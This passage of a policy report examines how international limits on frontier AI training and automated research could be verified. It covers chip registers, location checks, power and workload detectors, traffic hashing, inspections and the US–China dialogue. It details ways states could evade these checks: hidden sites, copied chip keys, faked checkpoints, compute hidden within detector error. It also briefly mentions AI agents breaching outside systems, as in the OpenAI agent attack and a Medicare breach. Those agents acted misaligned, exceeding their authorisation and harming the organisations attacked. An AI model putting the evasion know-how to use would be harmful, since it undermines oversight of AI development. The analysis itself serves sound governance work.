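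| Chips | Power | Time to complete 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days |
| 5,000 | 5 MW | 580 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years |

A state that wanted to finish a forbidden run within a year would need about 7,900 chips and 8 megawatts, slightly less than satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors who relied on satellites alone could therefore miss a run, but only if it took about a year or more. A 5,000-chip run would have to stay secret for 19 months, and in that time someone might trace the chips or an employee might talk.

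This protection weakens over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for the same result, the 5,000-chip site would finish in 290 days. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a site with the same computing power would use less electricity. And if the agreement set its limit at 10^25 FLOP, the EU's current threshold, about 800 chips could exceed it within a year.

### Finding the chips

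A chip register lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. No international register exists, but Epoch AI has made estimates from public sources, which Koopmanschap and Barten summarise. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Epoch AI had identified facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

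An official register that required owners to declare their chips would fill many of these gaps. But even if it were 99% complete, it would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for 40 sites with 5,000 chips each.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count and register chips as they leave the factory, then check the location and owner of a random sample until the chips are retired. If a company had moved 5,000 of its 100,000 registered chips elsewhere, an inspector who checked 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The main difficulty would be chips sold before the register began.

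Analysts can search satellite images for data centres without the cooperation of the country under inspection. They look mainly for cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse, and can confirm what they find with building permits and company documents. Electricity records can also reveal a large site and give a rough estimate of its computing power. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other tools, and don't think the images would reliably reveal a site that a state had hidden.

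Location checks could help show whether a chip is at its registered location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip is on the wrong continent, but not which building it is in. As introduced, the Chip Security Act, one of the bills Amodei wants Congress to pass, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

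Location checks work only if nobody can copy the chip's key. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips could withstand a determined state. The checks are therefore more useful against smugglers than against a government with its own chip laboratories. Physical inspection doesn't depend on the key, because the inspector can see that the chip is in its rack.

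### Checking what the chips do

Cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls these job records the most immediately available form of monitoring. Inspectors could add up the chip-hours and look for a shortfall, as the auditor did at Larkspur. But the operator writes the records, and under an international agreement its government might help falsify them, so inspectors need evidence that neither the operator nor its government controls.

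Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random and rerun the training from the saved copies on chips they trust. If the result roughly matches the developer's next saved copy, the developer probably did that part of the training as declared. The match can only be approximate because large training runs produce slightly different numbers each time. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests to detect fakes.

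The time needed to check a training run depends on how often the developer saves the model. Suppose that 5% of the intervals between saves in the 29-day run are falsely reported. Inspectors who repeat 59 intervals chosen at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. If the developer saves hourly and the inspectors use a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, each interval takes 100 hours to repeat, and all 59 take about eight months. If the developer saves every minute, all 59 take about four days, but saving a huge model that often would slow down the original run.

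Re-running a developer's declared work can confirm the declaration, but doesn't reveal other work on the same chips. A power meter might, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* With a meter alone, inspectors could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind used to define capacity. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions helped them, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

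That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of a 100,000-chip site still equals 5,900 chips running at full speed. If the result holds for newer chips, a hidden project inside a big, well-known data centre could be larger than the secret 5,000-chip site in the table. Inspectors should therefore check the sites they know about as well as look for secret ones.

Network traffic can show what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model, while chips that serve customers need much less coordination. Devices on the cables could record a sample of this traffic and compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues say the most informative devices would have to read the links between individual chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

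Electrical signals may be an easier way to make the same distinction. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detector that had learned only what permitted work looks like caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson also cites two other 2026 studies whose detectors identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy but did much worse against some disguises they had not learned.

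The detector was tested on a single chip running a small model, which is very different from a data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips triggered alarms together, which could work for a large training run but would miss small experiments. The detector can also fail without warning if the recordings of permitted work are wrong. Inspectors can run some training themselves to see whether the detector reacts, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every such failure.

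*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal it. A device on each outside connection would compute the hashes, and inspectors would receive only these. The inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 of them would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

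The researchers have not built the device, but they estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device is meant to make it hard to send the results of hidden work out of the data centre through the cables. It would not stop the work itself, and it depends on guards and cameras to watch everything else that leaves.

### Inspectors and staff

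Inspectors on site can count chips, compare their serial numbers with the register, and check that nobody has opened a meter's seal. They can also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. Cameras can monitor the chips between visits. Existing technology is enough for all of this, but inspectors need permission to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives member states the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

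As a last resort, inspectors could have a data centre's electricity cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this makes known sites manageable even if every method of checking what the chips are computing proves unreliable. The threat is credible only if the host country has agreed to such a cutoff in advance, since inspectors can't shut down a foreign data centre by force.

Employees know things that monitoring equipment can't detect. A formal programme would give them a protected channel to the inspectors and regular meetings in person, so that an employer couldn't quietly prevent a report. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to people in dangerous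 positions and their whole families.

Insiders are more likely to expose a violation when more of them know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a project with 20 people, it would be 18%. A government that vetted and watched its staff could reduce both figures. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to report a violation, although a large data centre would still need people to build and maintain it.

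### Why automated research is harder to check

Research needs far fewer chips at a time than a large training run. Scher cites an analysis of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. At the speed assumed above, eight chips complete 10^21 FLOP in under four days. The hidden 5,000-chip site, which needs 19 months for one forbidden training run, could complete more than 60,000 experiments of this size in a year.

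Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and so has an interest in showing that research limits can work. But Scher acknowledges in the paper knowing of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world.

Research by AI agents is also hard to distinguish from ordinary customer use. Chips do much the same work when a bank engineer asks a model to fix a program as when one of Larkspur's agents writes training code, so the two would be hard to tell apart with a power meter or traffic monitor. Kimpson's detector classifies ordinary model use as permitted work. It might detect when an agent starts an experiment that trains a model, but not when the agent is planning the experiment or analysing the results.

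| Tool | Use against a large training run | Use against automated research | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Shows who has enough chips | Little, because a few chips are enough | Public estimates only |
| Satellite and power data | Finds most large sites | Little | In use |
| Location checks on chips | Reveal chips moved abroad | Little | Doubtful against a state |
| Job records | Show chip-hours used | Some, if the labels are honest | Companies already keep them |
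| Re-running samples | Confirms a declared run | Confirms declared experiments only | Needs secure clusters and further research |
| Classifying workloads | Detects undeclared training | Detects some experiments, but not agents' other work | Laboratory tests |
| Hashes of outside traffic | Make results harder to remove | Allow checks on what agents send and receive through those cables | Design only |
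| On-site inspection | Counts chips and checks meters | Good, if inspectors can read code and logs | Long used for nuclear and chemical sites |
| Protected channels for staff | Can reveal a hidden run | Can reveal a hidden project, if people know of it | Could start soon |

The most useful tools for checking limits on automated research examine its content. Scher proposes that AI systems screen leading companies' code and experiment logs, as well as the requests that agents send to models, and pass only suspicious cases to a person. Companies already filter requests for dangerous uses, so extending the filters to AI research would be fairly simple. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the filter covered every chip, or that nobody had found a way to fool it. Borderline cases, such as Larkspur's data-loading program, would also be harder to judge for an inspector who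 sees only the filter's result than for a domestic auditor who can question the engineer.

Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code of every large training run at known sites and ask about any method they haven't seen before. Many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research group would eventually want a big cluster to test its ideas. The reviews wouldn't expose the small experiments, but they would make it harder to benefit from them. A group with a large secret data centre could avoid the review, which is another reason to keep track of chips.

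Other tools lose value as research becomes more automated. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so they are easier to monitor, but that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do their work. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both rare experts and chips, but might later need only chips and a copy of a capable model. But a government can record everything an AI agent does without the legal and moral objections raised by doing the same to a person.

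### Secrecy, tampering and delay

Inspections could expose developers' trade secrets, and a state's data centres may also hold military or medical data. The usual proposal is to bring the tests to the data. Inspectors would run them on a secure cluster whose outside connections the developer controls, and take away little more than a pass or fail result. UK AISI has already tried confidential testing on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues point to a precedent for sharing the locations of data centres. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

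The monitoring devices could be used for spying or sabotage. Both sides would therefore have to agree on a simple, open design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. Cankaya and colleagues' design also avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. The operator can see every hash sent to the inspectors, and so can check that nothing else is sent with it.

Checks built into the chips are more vulnerable to tampering by the operator, who keeps the chips in its own building for years, and manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after sale. Baker and colleagues would do more of the checking with separate, sealed devices that inspectors can examine and replace. They would also combine several methods that fail for different reasons. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and a cheater couldn't defeat them all in the same way, together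 they would catch it about 88% of the time.

The objection with the weakest answer is that states could use hidden sites. Scher considers this the most difficult problem. As the computation needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of the system. Tracking new chips would stop a secret stockpile from growing, and a state would have to keep old chips working without normal supplies. Intelligence agencies and informants could find some of what satellites miss. But Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could prevent violations indefinitely while chips and methods keep improving. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

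An agreement could slow research even if it didn't catch every violation. If governments made certain research a crime, most companies would stop doing it and investors would withdraw their money. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies more to companies and individuals than to a secret state programme, which wouldn't need investors.

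Governments could misuse these powers, using employee monitoring and search warrants for researchers' computers to suppress critics or legitimate science. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large amounts of computing, and Scher prefers automated checks that show a person only the suspicious cases. The first safeguard conflicts with checking automated research, because inspectors have to search more people's computers to find smaller experiments.

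How soon each method of checking could be ready depends partly on its cost. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each, and manufacturers would first have to design the new chips. Sensors and network devices can be added to existing data centres, but a thorough system might need millions of them. Staff reporting channels, interviews and chip declarations could start much sooner, so an early agreement would have to rely mainly on them while engineers tested the hardware.

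Much of that testing doesn't require a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest running pilot projects with willing companies, then having outside experts try to defeat the tools, and only then mass-producing them. They found little funding for this work: $4.1 million in grants for one type of monitoring hardware in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced for related research in 2025. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the July letter that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

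## Building an international arrangement

Companies can test monitoring tools on their own, but governments have to agree on the limits those tools would check. At least four international forums now deal with advanced AI, but none can inspect a company or stop a release.

### The institutes, the G7 and the UN

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

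The network's members compare methods and run joint tests. In the first joint test, testers from the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same tasks to Meta's Llama 3.1 and learned that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise tested agents, including whether they leaked sensitive data. The network can't require a developer to hand over a model, so its members use published models or whatever access each has negotiated.

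The G7 relies on a questionnaire that asks companies how they follow its 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has collected the answers since February 2025, and about 20 organisations responded in the first round. Readers can compare the responses because the questions are the same for everyone, but companies write their own answers and participation is voluntary.

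In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts write an annual report but don't prescribe policy. The US voted against the panel's appointment. The Global Dialogue is a forum for all member states, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI.

### The US–China dialogue

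US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. China's commerce ministry said the round was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade talks gives the dialogue senior leaders, but the dialogue could suffer if the trade truce lapses. Sky News Arabia reports that the truce is due to end on 10 January 2027.

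Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", but the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026".

On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for that exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). United Daily News then reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. As of 4 December, there was no public confirmation that officials had met that day, and no public account of any discussion.

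The two sides had described different agendas. Bessent expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary mentioned neither subject. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed definitions of serious risk, rules for reporting incidents and a role for more countries. The incident rules would set deadlines and consequences for failing to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before release, which is close to Bessent's first item.

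Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. President Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding on nuclear weapons in 2024, and that one did appear in both governments' written accounts. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

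### What the incident channel lacks

The governments haven't said who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what the recipient of an alert should do. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare breach had happened in China, it would have required an alert under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

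Triolo also points out that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report to it. The United States has an instruction from a task force, which probably isn't binding. If an OpenAI agent entered a Chinese ministry's server tomorrow, the American official on the channel might not know about it until Chinese officials called.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack, and cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. One important difference is that those governments controlled their own missiles, while AI agents belong to companies that may not know what the agents have done. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to trace the attack to its own agents. Officials therefore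 need to be able to use the crisis channel to say they don't yet know whether an agent came from their country.

A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident. To be believed, an innocent government might have to share the agent's logs, which could reveal what the model can do. Chan suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive.

### The request to test American models first

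Even close allies have disagreed about access. In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

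The stated reason was to let the government secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Either American testers had access to it first, or officials hadn't applied the policy to every model.

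OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report. Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. Its announcement also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model, but added that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. The British government said it continued to work closely with Washington and both companies.

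The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request within weeks. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). UK AISI's December results for a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with a reversal, at least for OpenAI. Mythos 5.1 is the only model publicly known to have been withheld.

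Developers may not allow enough time for one government to test after the other. If Larkspur offered American officials the full 30 days before its release on 1 June, and UK AISI had to wait for them to finish, the British testers would receive the model on the same day as customers. The American concern about security is reasonable, since each extra copy of a model could be stolen. But UK AISI has found flaws in American models before their release, and delaying its tests could leave such flaws for criminals to find.

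### Five possible agreements

The first three designs in the table extend existing arrangements, and the last two would need an agreement between the US and China.

| Design | Who joins | What they exchange | What happens on a breach | First step without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of tests | Testing institutes, perhaps the US and UK first | Results, methods and the exact version tested | Others stop accepting that institute's results | Two institutes test the same model and compare results |
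| Shared incident register | Governments with their own reporting rules | Notices in a common format | A government that withholds notices loses access to others' | Send a copy of each notice to the victim's government |
| Common reporting on automated research | Countries with frontier developers | A few agreed figures each quarter | Members publish the name of whoever didn't report | Add the questions to the OECD's form |
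| US–China agreement with inspections | The US and China, then other hosts of large data centres | Lists of chips and sites, training records, access for inspectors | The other side suspends its own limits | Test the tools at a willing company |
| Treaty that halts development | A coalition led by the US and China | Chip locations, training records and access to sites | Sanctions at first, and force as a last resort | Register new chips as they leave the factory |

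Drug regulators already practise mutual recognition. Under an agreement between the US and the EU, each side can rely on the other's inspections of medicine factories and still carry out its own. For AI, the institutes would first have to agree on the number of attempts, the token budget and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities. Otherwise, they could disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they ran different tests. Mutual recognition would also be difficult for the US cyber threshold while that threshold remains classified.

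A register of AI incidents could use the common format for describing them that the OECD published in 2025. Agreeing on which incidents to report is harder than agreeing on a format, and companies would be more reluctant to contribute if the register named them. Figures on automated research are even more sensitive, because they could show a rival how close a country's companies are to replacing their researchers. Governments might exchange ranges, such as 20% to 30%, without sharing the exact numbers.

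Baker and colleagues' RAND paper draws on nuclear inspection for an AI agreement between rivals. Some of the methods carry over, but the politics are different. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections are compulsory for states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. An AI agreement would have to open the sites of the two leading powers from the start. The materials differ too, because few ordinary uses of uranium resemble making a bomb, whereas chips used to train a forbidden model can be switched within a day to ordinary work such as customer service for a bank.

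*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues, proposes the strictest design. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the compute limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in 29 days at a site far too small for satellites to detect reliably. The draft would therefore require owners to place any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit.

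### American, Chinese and European positions

At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported the same week that Trump had said both he and Xi wanted regulations. The two statements are compatible only if he meant that each country should write its own rules.

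A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China is willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi told Trump at the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement commits China to inspections.

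The EU has its own binding rules in the AI Act, which requires officials to take "international approaches" into account in its codes of practice. The EU also signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But that treaty largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use, so it has the same gap as most national laws. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency next year.

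### Whether rivals would keep a deal

A treaty without checks can fail completely. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Inspections can deter cheating if they catch enough of it. If a state gains G from cheating undetected and loses L when caught, it benefits from cheating on average when the chance of being caught is below G / (G + L). If G is three times L, inspectors have to catch more than 75% of violations to deter cheating.

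G, the gain a government expects from cheating, depends partly on what it believes about AI. A government that sees advanced AI mainly as a weapon will value a secret lead highly. One that expects to lose control of the AI has much less reason to cheat, since it would be among the victims. Shared evidence about accidents could therefore make an agreement more stable even before inspections work well.

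A US lead makes an agreement to stop AI development safer for the US and riskier for China. Suppose the US is nine months ahead when both stop, and each country needs four months to discover cheating by the other. If China cheats and progresses at the usual pace, it is still five months behind when the US finds out, whereas cheating by the US would extend its lead to 13 months. If automated research tripled the pace, four months of cheating would produce a year's worth of progress, and China could end up three months ahead.

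Bessent wants American developers to keep their lead because he considers it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Wiblin thinks stricter export controls would strengthen America's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty. Chan says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that confidence in the lead gives Trump more room to approve talks, but he calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations adds that any agreement is harder to reach because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

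These arguments explain why the US might feel able to negotiate, but not why China would accept a freeze that left it permanently behind. China would probably ask for something in return, and access to chips is an obvious candidate. Export controls are useful in that negotiation only if the US is willing to relax them. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened them, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.
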